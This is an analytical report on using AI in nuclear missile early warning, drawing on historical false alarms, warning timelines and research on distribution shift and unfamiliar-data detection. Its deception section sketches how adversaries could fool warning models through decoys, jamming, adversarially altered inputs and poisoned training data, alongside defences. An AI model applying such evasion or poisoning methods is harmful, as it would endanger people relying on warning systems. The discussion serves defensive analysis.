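A learned fault detector would probably have flagged missile counts that jumped between zero, two, 200 and 2,020. But the automatic check that engineers installed after June 3 to detect a repeat of that error did not immediately detect it when it recurred three days later. A learned detector could fail for the same reason if its developers trained it on too few kinds of fault.

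Agahi suggests that AI could check sensor readings for signs of malfunction, and notes that technical failures caused several past false alarms. This check would have found nothing wrong during the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, because the sensors were working. A message confirming this might even have made the false displays more convincing. To catch these errors, the check would also have had to cover the computers and messages, and compare what the sensors detected with what the displays showed.

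Merging the data could also have done harm. Officers became suspicious partly because the Pentagon's numbers differed from SAC's. A program that averaged or reconciled the numbers before anyone saw them would have removed that clue.

Accounts differ on how dangerous these alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because people evaluated the data at each step. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the Archive summarises, argues that officers might have gone further if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time or if relations had been more tense. The officers' conduct in 1980 supports the senators' conclusion but does not refute Sagan's argument, because neither of those conditions arose.

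In a popular story about these alarms, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski gets a call at three in the morning and prepares to wake the president. The story is weak evidence of how far either alarm escalated, because sources disagree about which one prompted the call. The Archive's 2012 account dates it to November 1979, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* dates it to June 1980.

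### Real rockets with harmless purposes

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, says President Boris Yeltsin was mistakenly alerted to a possible American missile strike. Barrett and colleagues say the first indications resembled a submarine-launched Trident missile, and they treat the event as roughly equivalent to a "missile attack conference" in the US warning system. The alarm ended within minutes, once it was clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

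The radar had correctly detected a real rocket, so a false-track filter would probably have kept the track, and an infrared satellite with a clear view would have confirmed the launch. Better tracking could have helped by showing sooner where the rocket would land. A program that identified rockets by their flight paths might also have helped, but it would have needed examples of research rockets, which are much rarer than missiles in military training data.

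Knowing about the planned launch would have helped the Russian radar crews most. By most accounts, Norway had announced its 1995 research rocket launch in advance, but the notice did not reach them. A current language model could compare a new track with thousands of such notices in seconds, but it could not have found one held in another ministry's files. Someone would still have had to connect the two offices, and an ordinary database would then have been enough to match the track to the notice.

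A launch notice also can't prove that a rocket is harmless, because an attacker could send a false notice. Software could lower its estimate of the probability of attack when a launch matched a notice in place, time and direction, and raise it again if the rocket left the announced path.

Better prediction might have helped more in a similar case, the threat assessment conference of March 15, 1980. A Soviet submarine launched four missiles during training near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, and one appeared to be headed for the United States. A more accurate estimate of its course might have ruled out American territory sooner. Software with data on how often Soviet crews trained there could also have suggested that the launch was an exercise.

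### What Petrov's judgement proves

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer during the 1983 satellite alarm, decided that it was probably false and did not report an attack. According to Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, he reasoned that the United States was unlikely to begin a nuclear war with only five missiles and that the warning system was new and relatively untested.

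Software could represent both of Petrov's considerations, although people often cite him as proof that a machine should not make such judgements. Engineers could give a new satellite a high and uncertain false alarm rate, and use Bayes' rule to account for the number of missiles. Suppose only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with five missiles or fewer, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The small number would then divide the odds of attack by 50, reducing a 50% chance of attack to about 2%.

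The 1-in-100 figure would have to come from someone's beliefs about American strategy. If one attack in five began with a few missiles, perhaps to destroy radars or kill leaders, the chance would fall only to 29%. An adversary who learned of the rule could also exploit it by attacking with a few missiles first.

Petrov's reasoning would have given the wrong answer in November 1979. Under these assumptions, large numbers of missiles are more typical of real attacks than of false alarms, so the simulated mass raid would have raised the estimated chance of attack from 50% to about 66%. The reasoning worked for Petrov because the satellite falsely reported only a few missiles.

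Political context could have misled a program in 1983 as well. Barrett and colleagues count the months around that September, when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, among the tensest of the early 1980s. A program that raised its estimate of the chance of attack whenever relations worsened would have made the alarm seem more credible. Petrov also knew about the tension but gave more weight to how strange the reported attack was. Messmer warns that there is little data on nuclear crises from which an AI system could learn to make such a judgement.

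bidt argues that empathy mattered too, because Petrov did not want to be responsible for millions of deaths. Designers could build in a similar reluctance by requiring stronger evidence before a program reported an attack. But that reluctance would operate during a real attack too.

Petrov's one correct decision is weak evidence that people are better than machines. One success in one trial rules out, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. Petrov is famous because he was right, and another officer on duty that night might have decided differently. Reporting the alarm also might not have led to war, since by Podvig's account the Soviet General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before launching.

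The American alarms are better evidence that people can reject false warnings, because officers at several command posts independently reached the same conclusion and had sensor data to support it. But someone who dismissed every warning without looking at it would also have been right in all five cases, so the record can't show how well people, or programs, would recognise a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed this in 1980, when they described an air of confusion after officers had realised the data were false and asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began with the same kind of stray data.

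## How much time AI can save

Officers took several minutes to dismiss the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. In a real attack, the missile's flight time limits how long officers and the president have. AI can't extend that time and could only shorten some of the steps that use it up.

### The timeline of an attack

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, produced the most detailed public timeline of a Russian attack with land-based missiles. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) assumes that the president decides to launch American missiles before the Russian warheads land. It gives no timeline for a missile fired from a nearby submarine, so the second column below is an estimate. The estimate assumes that people work no faster than in Blair's case and that the missile travels 2,000 km on the most energy-efficient path, which takes about 12 minutes according to orbital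 mechanics.

| Step | Intercontinental missile (minutes after launch) | Submarine missile (minutes after launch) | What mainly sets the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile clears high cloud | 0.75 | 0.75 | Physics |
| Satellite detects the plume | 1 | 1 | Physics |
| Software forms a track | Seconds later | Seconds later | Software |
| Warning teams give a first assessment | 4 | 4 | People and software |
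| Officers reach the president and advisers | 4 to 9 | 4 to 9 | People |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9 to 10 | 9 to 10 | People |
| Radar detects the missile | 10 to 15 | 3 to 4 | Physics |
| Latest moment to decide | 17 | 2 | Whatever time is left |
| Staff send the order and crews authenticate it | 17 to 22 | 2 to 7 | People and software |
| American missiles leave their silos | 22 to 27 | 7 to 12 | The launch plan |
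| First enemy warheads land | 27 to 30 | 12 | Physics |

The cloud figure is also an estimate, based on cloud tops at 10 km and a missile accelerating at 10 m/s². In clear weather, a satellite could detect the plume sooner.

The president's decision time is what remains after the other steps:

decision time = flight time − time to warn and brief − time to order and launch

This gives 27 − 10 − 10 = 7 minutes for the intercontinental missile and 12 − 10 − 10 = −8 minutes for the submarine missile. The negative result means the United States could not launch all its silo-based missiles in time if everyone followed the normal steps at the normal pace. The accident model by Barrett and colleagues allows a leader about three minutes in a submarine attack, which implies officers would rush or skip some steps. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan face short flight times even from land-based missiles.

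Estimates of the president's decision time vary. The Japan Times (2017) reported Blair's view that the president would have at most ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to establish that an attack is under way. Waiting for radar confirmation may explain much of the difference. In Blair's timeline, the president can start deliberating at minute 10, but radar may not confirm the attack until minute 15, which would leave a president who waited for confirmation only two minutes.

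The steps after the decision seem to have changed little in decades. According to a 1975 RAND report in National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. In Blair's timeline, the first missiles leave their silos about five minutes after the decision and would need another minute or two to climb that high.

### What faster processing could return

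The comparison below assumes that better software detects the missile five seconds sooner and takes a minute off the first assessment. Five seconds fits the earlier finding that a better detector saves very little time. A minute is a generous guess, because the three minutes between detection and assessment include people checking the data and talking to each other.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
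| Launch to first detection | 60 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Detection to first assessment | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Reaching and briefing the president | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Ordering and launching | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| **Decision time, intercontinental missile** | 7 minutes | 8 minutes 5 seconds |
| Part of it left after radar confirmation | 2 to 7 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| **Decision time, submarine missile** | −8 minutes | −6 minutes 55 seconds |

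An extra minute on top of seven would be useful. But even software that made the assessment instantaneous would save only three minutes, and officers would have no time to check the result. Meeting the Pentagon's target of processing new data in two to five seconds would help only to the extent that computers cause today's delay, and no public figure shows how much of it they cause.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a federally funded research centre, reached a similar conclusion in a study that Congress required. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019) found that in a large-scale attack, even perfect detection "would buy only additional seconds or minutes." It suggests giving priority to reducing false alarms, because a little more warning time would help so little.

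For an intercontinental missile, the extra minute also comes entirely before radar confirmation, so the president has longer to consider a warning from satellites alone but no more time after radar confirms it. Software can't speed up the confirmation, because a ground radar can't detect the missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. Only a better-placed radar, such as one on a ship or in orbit, could confirm the attack sooner.

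If a submarine fired a missile from close by, radar could detect it after three or four minutes, while officers were still trying to reach the president. Getting the right people on the line would then be the slowest step, so better communications might save more time than better analysis. The time saved still couldn't make launch under attack possible at the normal pace, but it could give the president a better chance of escaping.

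### Where the larger gains are

#### Earlier sensing

Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines off the American coast would probably escape detection today for their whole flight. A cruise missile flying at 900 km an hour takes about half an hour to cover 500 km, so detecting it soon after launch could give as much warning as an intercontinental missile does. Machine learning could help pick such a missile out of ordinary air traffic and ground clutter, but only if some sensor covers the area.

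Chambers and colleagues are most worried about decision time in an attack on national leaders by a cruise missile or hypersonic glider. A few extra minutes could let the president leave the target area, and a president who expects to survive has less reason to order a launch immediately.

Russia could gain more than the United States from earlier detection. Postol (2022) estimates that Russian leaders would get seven or eight minutes of radar warning of a submarine-launched missile, a third to a quarter of the warning time American leaders have. In the 2,000 km example, a satellite that detected the launch after one minute would add two or three minutes to the radar's warning, more than the assumed gain from AI.

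New sensors save time only if commanders trust them. Hays (2026), a former Pentagon adviser on space policy, notes in *On the Precipice* that the SBIRS satellites have been rigorously certified for nuclear warning. An alert from them alone might be enough to wake the president. Hays asks how much weight officers should give to lower-quality data from large groups of newer, uncertified satellites. If officers waited for SBIRS anyway, an earlier report from an uncertified satellite would save them little time.

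#### Better displays and briefings

The Congressional Research Service (2024) describes an emergency conference in which the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers tell the president about the possible attack. The commander of Strategic Command then explains the options for responding. Blair says this briefing takes about a minute, most other advisers speak only if the president asks them to, and some fail to join the call in time even during exercises.

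Much of the process relies on speech. Chambers and colleagues expected officers to describe the most urgent attacks by voice or video, with weaker visual aids than a president gets in a hurricane briefing. According to Hayes, regional warning units read launch reports aloud in a fixed format, then poll the listeners one by one. He thinks the warning centres also use "walkers", officers who go from console to console to collect and reconcile information.

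AI could do some of that reconciling continuously and put the result on one screen. A clear display that let the president understand the attack in one minute instead of two would save as much time as the assumed gain in processing. The Air Force was developing a display for this purpose in 2019. Chambers and colleagues wanted it to be available wherever the president was, to keep up with events, and to be simple without hiding important details. A summary that left out a disagreement between sensors would save a few seconds but leave the president without needed information.

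#### Dismissing false alarms sooner

When a warning is false, software is most useful if it helps officers find the cause before the president has to decide. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, a false alarm of a submarine attack has just over a 40% chance of still being unexplained when the leader's three minutes run out.

- With one more minute before the deadline, the chance falls to 32%.
- If AI halves the average time needed to explain an alarm, the chance falls to 18%.

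The leader would need six minutes instead of three to get the same benefit from extra time alone. Under these assumptions, helping officers explain false alarms is worth more than helping them detect missiles sooner. Three minutes would have been too short in November 1979, when officers took almost six minutes to dismiss an apparent attack that included submarine missiles.

The gain depends on the explanation being correct. A program that quickly labelled a real attack as a test or a reflection would instead leave the president less time. It would therefore be safer for the program to suggest a cause and show the evidence, and for officers to keep preparing the conference until they had confirmed the cause. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 32 specialists, lists better confidence in warnings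 as one of the main opportunities.

### Would leaders get more time or use less?

Strategic Command told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Its commander, Admiral Correll, has since said that AI will support people in key decisions, not replace them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He expects AI to detect signs of change before an analyst could, which would give intelligence agencies more time to warn leaders.

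AI could help people decide faster or give them longer to decide. Hays argues for longer deliberation, saying that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, which would leave time for longer conferences with more participants.

Critics doubt that this would happen. In February 2025, 30 specialists in AI and nuclear policy met for a workshop in Washington. The Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), describes the expected benefits for decision time and stability as "untested against alternative approaches". Some participants welcomed the idea of a longer decision window, but others warned that AI could shorten it, because fast analysis encourages fast decisions and speeds up the whole conflict.

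Software doesn't change a missile's flight time, so it can't directly reduce the time available to respond to an attack, but it can lead people to use less of that time. A president who sees a finished assessment and a recommended response after three minutes may feel that there is nothing left to discuss. Commanders may also move deadlines forward, requiring a warning team with faster software to report after two minutes instead of three. The saved minute would then go to a later step or go unused.

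The critics' case is stronger in a conventional war before any nuclear launch, when no missile's flight time sets the deadline. SIPRI warned in June 2025 that AI outside nuclear systems could also reduce the time available for decisions. If both sides use AI to find targets and plan strikes within minutes, each has less time to work out whether an attack on a radar or satellite was meant to prepare for a nuclear strike.

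Commanders could reserve the saved time for checking. Chambers and colleagues suggest spending time gained from better sensors on consulting advisers and comparing options. In the example above, the first assessment could still be due four minutes after launch, and officers could use the extra 65 seconds to compare the original satellite tracks or call another command post. This would improve the warning but would not give the president more time to decide.

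Commanders might drop a rule that requires a checking period in a crisis, just as regional warning units can already drop one of their two release steps in wartime. Software could enforce the delay, but few commanders would accept a system that held back a warning they believed was real.

Neither side has much evidence. No published exercise seems to have measured how long leaders deliberated with and without AI. The Pentagon could run one by giving similar groups of officials the same simulated attack and changing only the software. It would need to record how long they spent questioning the warning and whether they reached the right conclusion, since a longer discussion isn't necessarily a better one. There is probably time for such tests, because Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that integrating AI into nuclear operations is a lower priority for the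 Pentagon than its other uses of AI.

### Other ways to gain time

The seven-minute limit exists mainly because the United States wants to be able to fire its land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. A submarine on patrol is very hard to find, and bombers can take off if they get enough warning. Missiles in silos can't move, so the president has to launch them or risk losing them. In Blair's timeline, American submarines start launching 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, when Russian warheads are already landing. The submarines can still launch after the attack, as long as someone with authority survives to send the order.

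| Option | Time it might add | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faster processing of warning data | About a minute, perhaps three | People may simply decide sooner |
| Advisers who have practised | No published estimate | Senior officials have little time to train |
| Forces that can survive an attack | Hours or days, if leaders trust them to survive | Cost, and political resistance to mobile missiles |
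| Command networks that can survive an attack | Hours or days, if leaders trust them to survive | Enemies can attack them by many routes |
| No launch under attack | Hours or days | Possible loss of deterrence |
| Missiles that take hours to make ready | Hours or days | A race to make them ready in a crisis |

Giving up launch under attack would add far more time than AI could, because the president would wait until warheads had landed. A government could do this through a private change of policy, a public promise, or physical changes that delay any launch. It could also scrap its silo missiles.

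Defenders of the current posture say the option to launch helps prevent an attack. Chambers and colleagues argue that Russia would be less confident of destroying American missiles if it knew they might already have left their silos. An attacker who expected the missiles to stay in their silos could plan to destroy them and then demand surrender. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* adds that Russia would have to deal with 400 missiles spread across 450 silos, and 45 launch control centres.

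The number of silos is a good argument for keeping the missiles but a weaker one for launching them quickly, because Russia would have to attack hundreds of targets whether or not the president planned to wait. The uncertainty argument is more relevant, but its force depends on how much the option of launching quickly adds to the threat from submarines, which could retaliate anyway. Chambers and colleagues themselves say that American policy has long been not to rely on launching after a warning, and that only a massive attack with a good chance of success would create much pressure to do so. They consider such an attack extremely unlikely.

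Their objections to taking missiles off alert are more convincing. In a crisis, both sides might rush to put their missiles back on alert, and each would have a reason to strike before the other had finished. Crews might also lose skill if they no longer trained for an immediate launch. But these objections don't apply to a policy of keeping missiles on alert and launching them only after confirmed explosions.

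Chambers and colleagues also argued in 2019 that adversaries showed little fear of an American first strike, since Russia and China kept most of their mobile missiles in garrison. This evidence is out of date, at least for China. Gebara (2026) told Congress that China is moving toward launching on warning.

Making forces and command systems harder to destroy avoids much of the argument about deterrence. A president who trusts them to survive can wait without giving up the option to launch. The United States can already send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert in a crisis. The Obama administration considered mobile land-based missiles to lengthen decision time but decided against them. Command networks may be the more urgent problem, because surviving submarines can't retaliate if no valid order reaches them. Improving those networks takes years, and adversaries are developing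 ways to attack them in space and cyberspace.

Chambers and colleagues judged that preparing senior advisers and improving the decision process would bring the most benefit for the lowest cost. They drew on 33 interviews, a workshop and two tabletop exercises, and acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective. Still, their proposal addresses the six minutes that Blair allows for reaching and briefing the president, which better sensor processing would not shorten. A new administration could begin exercises for its advisers within weeks, using existing equipment.

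## Rare events, new weapons and deception

No large nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so developers have to train and test warning software on other events. Participants in the workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists concluded that AI is riskiest in high-stakes uses with little real data and little chance for people to check the results. That description fits recognizing a nuclear attack better than it fits detecting a launch, because software can learn what a launch looks like from thousands of recordings.

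### Substitutes for a real attack

Missile tests provide recordings of the right weapons, but usually of one missile at a time, fired from a familiar range. Space launches are more common, but their rockets mostly go into orbit. Developers have to simulate what these recordings lack. Hruby and Miller expect them to use physical models of rocket combustion for new or little-tested missiles. Failures of the warning system itself are also rare, so developers would have to construct examples of those too, and could easily leave some out.

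Developers already use this approach to track spacecraft. *GURU* (2026) describes a program that recognises when a spacecraft changes its orbit. Because labelled real manoeuvres are scarce, the developers trained it entirely on about 200,000 simulated records. Its precision and recall (the share of manoeuvres it finds) were between 0.95 and 1. If the test manoeuvres were also simulated, these scores would show that the program had learned the simulator's physics, but not that it would recognise a real manoeuvre.

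Recent wars have added a lot of real data on missile and drone attacks. *Seconds Matter*, a Space Force article (Ayre, 2026), reports that Israel came under attack from more than 150 missiles within hours in April 2024, and that Iran launched nearly 200 more that October. In the war that began in February 2026, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days, according to *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. The CSIS assessment also reports that Russia has routinely launched 700 missiles and drones a day. Armstrong (2026) put Iran's total at 5,400 or more by April.

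These totals overstate how many launches are useful for training a missile detector. About four fifths of Iran's early launches were drones, which have no lasting rocket plume, and the Russian figure also includes drones.

The ballistic missiles are still valuable as data. Iran fired them in salvos, during a war whose fires and explosions could confuse an infrared sensor. They also tested the whole warning chain under load. *No one can hear you screen* (Combs, 2026) reports that General Stephen Whiting, head of US Space Command, said American systems were detecting Iranian launches and passing on the information in real time. Ayre says that a crew cut its processing times by more than 38% in October 2024, and credits lessons from the attacks in April.

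A nuclear attack on the United States would differ from Iran's missile attacks on Israel in many of the ways that affect a model's performance. Iran's launch sites are roughly 1,000 to 2,000 km from Israel, so its missiles usually burn their engines for less time than intercontinental ones. Iran also launched from one country, while a nuclear attack could include missiles from submarines in several oceans. Nuclear explosions could disturb the sensors themselves, and no American warning satellite now in service has operated through one in the atmosphere or in space. The wars are therefore good evidence about detecting launches and handling many at once, but weak evidence about assessing a nuclear attack.

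### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it has to process in use. It can make a good test result misleading, because an average depends on the mix of cases:

average miss rate = sum over all missile types of (share of launches × miss rate for that type)

Suppose a program misses 0.1% of familiar missiles and 50% of unfamiliar ones. It would miss about 0.6% of all missiles in a test where 1% are unfamiliar, but about 25% in a real attack where half are unfamiliar.

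The sensors are changing as well as the missiles. The United States launched its first Defense Support Program satellite in 1970, and Albon writes that the programme grew to 23 satellites. None still operates, so the longest archive of infrared launch data comes from retired sensors. Their successors in low orbit will record the same plume at a different size and brightness, against a moving background. Developers can convert old recordings to imitate a new sensor, but the converted data is partly simulated.

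A new weapon can also disrupt the comparison between sensors. Fractional orbital bombardment systems, which put a warhead into a partial orbit, could fly at a height of about 120 km. Wright and Fetter estimate that early-warning radars would detect such a warhead from perhaps 1,000 km away, instead of 4,000 to 5,000 km for an ordinary long-range missile. In their timeline, this delays radar confirmation from 10 minutes after launch to 15. A fusion program trained on ordinary missiles might treat the lack of radar detection in those five minutes as evidence of a false alarm. No country has deployed such a weapon since the 1980s, although China tested something similar in 2021, so there would be very few real examples for correcting the mistake.

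#### Measured drops in performance

No public study measures distribution shift in missile warning data, but researchers have measured it in related tasks. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested six pretrained models on satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing boats. One set of images came from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3, which resolves details of about 1.5 metres, and the other from the European Sentinel-1, which resolves about 20 metres. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for each type of ship, so guessing would score 33%. These are the results for the model that did best when the satellite stayed the same:

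| Training images | Balanced accuracy on Gaofen-3 images | Balanced accuracy on Sentinel-1 images |
|---|---|---|
| Gaofen-3 | 73.4% | 36.8% |
| Sentinel-1 | 32.0% | 53.2% |

The model did little or no better than guessing on images from Sentinel-1, a satellite it had not been trained on. Its score fell from 73.4% to 36.8%, partly because Sentinel-1 images are harder to classify; even a model trained on them reaches only 53.2%. Awais and colleagues trained only a small classifier on top of each model, and retraining the whole network might have reduced the drop.

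Overall accuracy can hide such a failure. Another of the six models, trained on Sentinel-1 images, classified 64% of the Gaofen-3 ships correctly, but only by labelling nearly everything as cargo, the most common type. It recognised no tankers or fishing boats. A warning model that recognised common missiles but not rare ones could also score well.

The infrared evidence is more encouraging. In *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on two datasets and tested them on a third. The table compares an established network, MSHNet, with their improved version and with the classic Top-Hat filter. Each cell gives the share of targets detected, then the false pixels per million.

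| Unfamiliar dataset | Top-Hat filter | MSHNet | Improved MSHNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUAA-SIRST | 90.7%, 194 | 95.4%, 15 | 97.2%, 2 |
| NUDT-SIRST | 69.4%, 77 | 78.4%, 38 | 82.5%, 32 |
| IRSTD-1K | 69.7%, 621 | 86.7%, 112 | 90.5%, 42 |

Both networks beat the hand-written filter on every unfamiliar dataset, but the number of false pixels was high. IrisNet produced only 0.37 false pixels per million when its developers trained it on some NUDT-SIRST images and tested it on others. MSHNet produced about 100 times as many, though it is a different network, so the gap is not an exact measure of the effect of unfamiliar data.

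More varied training data helped MSHNet, which found 80% to 83% of the targets in IRSTD-1K after training on one other dataset and 87% after training on two. Fu and colleagues noticed that the datasets differ mainly in how fine patterns line up within the images, so the improved version also varies this alignment artificially inside the network during training. On IRSTD-1K, that change alone cut false pixels by about two thirds.

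#### From simulation to real data

Two French studies come closest to addressing the problem of learning about a weapon from simulation. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, trained networks to recognise ten military vehicles from simulated radar images, then tested them on real images. Using the same vehicle models and training method, they got 80.6% accuracy with one simulator and 86.4% with another, so the difference came from the simulators' simplifying assumptions. Training on data from both gave 87.9%.

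They also warn that unusually realistic simulations can inflate test results. An earlier method reached almost 95% when its simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones in the test, but only 66% in a slightly less favourable test. Analysts simulating a foreign missile would rarely know it well enough to get such a close match.

In a follow-up, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) varied the ground under the vehicles, which changes how radar signals bounce. Leaving that variety out of training could lower accuracy by more than 4%. They then simulated 30 kinds of ground for each of 21,600 images, which took less than four hours on one graphics processor, and reached 87% accuracy. Developers can therefore cover any source of variation with little computing, but only if they have thought of it.

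### Flagging unfamiliar data

A model could be safer if it reported that an object was unlike anything in its training data. One method uses the model's own confidence and flags any answer below a set level. Another measures distance. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, *z*, and the developers compute the average list, μ, for each known type. The unfamiliarity score is the distance to the nearest average:

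unfamiliarity = smallest value of ‖*z* − μ‖ over all known types

The program flags an image if this score exceeds a threshold. The method fails if the network turns a new object into numbers close to those of a familiar one.

Awais and colleagues tested both methods by leaving one type of ship out of training. They then measured how often a ship of that type got a higher unfamiliarity score than a ship of a known type. Guessing would give 50%. The best result in each case ranged from 58% to 88%. For tankers in the Gaofen-3 images, the distance method reached 88%, but the confidence method reached at most 43%, so models tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar tankers than about familiar ships. No method was best in every case, and a developer could not know in advance which would work for an unknown missile.

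Newer methods do better with everyday objects. *SAM3-O2D2* (2026) uses a large image model to check whether an object of the reported kind is there. It mistook 6.6% of unfamiliar objects for familiar ones while wrongly flagging 5% of familiar ones. At the Space Force's rate of 6,500 potential missile events a month, flagging 5% would add about 11 cases a day for operators, which seems manageable.

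However, scores like these usually leave out objects that the detector never reported. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) found that in one standard test, the detector reported nothing in up to 59% of images with unfamiliar objects. When the researchers counted the missed objects, the methods correctly identified about 14% of unfamiliar objects that resembled known ones and only about 3% to 9% of the least similar objects.

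A missile's plume is much harder to overlook than an odd object in a street scene, so these percentages do not apply to launch detection. But the order of the steps matters in both cases. If a false-track filter has already discarded a strange track, a later check for unfamiliar tracks cannot recover it. It would be safer to run the check first and send unfamiliar tracks to an operator.

Models that keep learning in use must also avoid learning from the wrong data. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, found that current methods filter out unfamiliar data only imperfectly before updating the model. This is a reason for caution about the Pentagon's interest in software that retrains and redeploys automatically.

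### Deception

An adversary can also cause distribution shift deliberately, to hide an attack, make one missile look like many, or trigger so many false alarms that officers stop trusting the system. Some methods require access to the warning system or its data, but others don't.

| Method | Access needed | How cross-checking limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys | None | A decoy may imitate a missile's heat or its radar echo but not both |
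| Jamming or false signals aimed at a sensor | None | A sensor based on different physics may be unaffected |
| Data altered to fool a model | Usually access to the data | A separate model on another sensor is less likely to make the same mistake |
| Corrupted training data | Usually access to the developers' data or suppliers | It helps if the two models have no training data in common |
| Intrusion into networks | Access to computers or links | It helps if the sensors' reports travel by separate routes |

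Hruby and Miller consider machine learning especially vulnerable to altered and corrupted data. In the best-known demonstrations, researchers alter an image too slightly for a person to notice, and the model misclassifies it. Altering a digital file this way is much easier than altering the appearance of a plume that a satellite observes from 22,000 miles away. An adversary would also struggle to test the attack without a copy of the secret model.

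Data poisoning means adding examples to a model's training data that teach it to make mistakes. The fault may stay hidden until the model makes such a mistake. An adversary can influence some of the data without breaking into any system, because it decides what its own missile tests look like. Developers can record where each example came from and check the model against data from an independent source.

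Jamming and intrusion are already common in other systems. In the remarks Combs reported, Whiting said countries such as Russia prefer cyberattacks on satellite communication companies because they are easier, cheaper and harder to trace. He also described persistent jamming of satellite communications and GPS in recent wars. These remarks do not show that anyone has deceived a missile warning system.

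Software can recognise radar jamming even when the jamming makes the target harder to identify. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) tested a network that identifies both the target and the kind of jamming in radar data. In the hardest case, with noise and jamming each ten times as strong as the target's signal, the network identified the target about 76% of the time and the kind of jamming about 92% of the time. Telling officers that someone is jamming a radar may therefore be more reliable than giving them a best guess at the target.

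Requiring two sensors to agree protects better against faked attacks than hidden ones, because an adversary has to fool both sensors to fake an attack but may need to fool only one to hide a real attack. Officers can reduce this weakness by letting either sensor start an investigation and requiring both for a high-confidence assessment. This approach fails if an intruder controls a computer that handles both sensors' reports, which is another form of common-cause error.

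### Learned checks on sensors and data

Machine learning can also defend a warning system against faults and deception. A learned monitor can predict a sensor's reading from its recent behaviour, its temperature, the time of day and the readings of other sensors. If the actual reading differs from the prediction by much more than usual, the monitor raises an alert. The shortage of data is less serious here because sensors record their normal behaviour all the time.

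Suppose a satellite's aim drifts by a hundredth of a degree, enough to misplace a plume by about 6 km. The satellite also observes gas flares and other fixed heat sources. If it locates each one to within 2 km and the errors are independent, averaging over 25 sources reduces the error to 2/√25, or 0.4 km, so a shared shift of 6 km would stand out. Rule-based software could do this calculation. A learned monitor would be more useful for gradual faults that depend on heat, age and sunlight in ways that no engineer has written down.

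The monitor must not treat every disagreement as a fault. American officials counted about 200 missiles in Iran's attack of October 2024, while Israel counted 180. Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time* suggests that satellites detected all the launches, about 20 missiles failed soon afterwards, and Israeli radars detected only the rest. If so, a program that changed one count to match the other would have removed accurate information.

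An attack on a sensor may look like an ordinary breakdown, and the start of a nuclear attack would produce extremely unusual data. A monitor should therefore label suspicious data but leave them visible. It should also cover the computers and message links, where the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 began.

Hruby and Miller point out that rule-based software fails when nobody has written a rule for the situation, as happened with the moon in 1960. They say machine learning typically covers many more conditions if it has enough data, and the results from Fu and colleagues support this for infrared detection. After a failure, however, engineers can fix rule-based software by adding the missing rule, while they have to retrain and retest a learned model.

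### What testing can show

#### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, new software runs on live data alongside the existing system, but nobody acts on its output. At 6,500 potential missile events a month, a year would provide 78,000 cases. Engineers could measure false tracks, delays and crashes, and investigate every disagreement between the two systems. They would learn how the software performs in peacetime and perhaps in a regional war. But a year without a false warning would be only weak evidence against a fault that appears once in 20 years, and it would not show whether the software could detect a nuclear attack.

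#### Replay of archives

Engineers can test a program on known events by replaying old data. For example, they could train it only on data from before April 2024 and then replay the two Iranian attacks. If it missed none of about 350 missiles, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 0.9%. But that rule assumes the launches were independent, and launches of similar missiles from the same country are not.

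A harder test would leave one type of missile out of the training data, test the program on that type, and repeat this for every type in the archive, as Awais and colleagues did with ships. The results would estimate how well the program handles a new missile, although a future weapon could differ more from the known types than they do from one another. Camus and colleagues think real measurements may be more useful for adjusting simulations and testing models than for training them. That seems sensible for rare missiles, because a recording used in training can't provide an independent test.

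#### Simulated raids

Only simulation can test how warning software would handle a large nuclear attack. Warning crews at Buckley already rehearse with simulated launches, as BBC's *'Sparring in space'* describes. In similar simulations, engineers could add missiles until the software lost tracks, counted missiles twice or slowed down. They could also switch off sensors, add jamming and mix in unfamiliar missiles.

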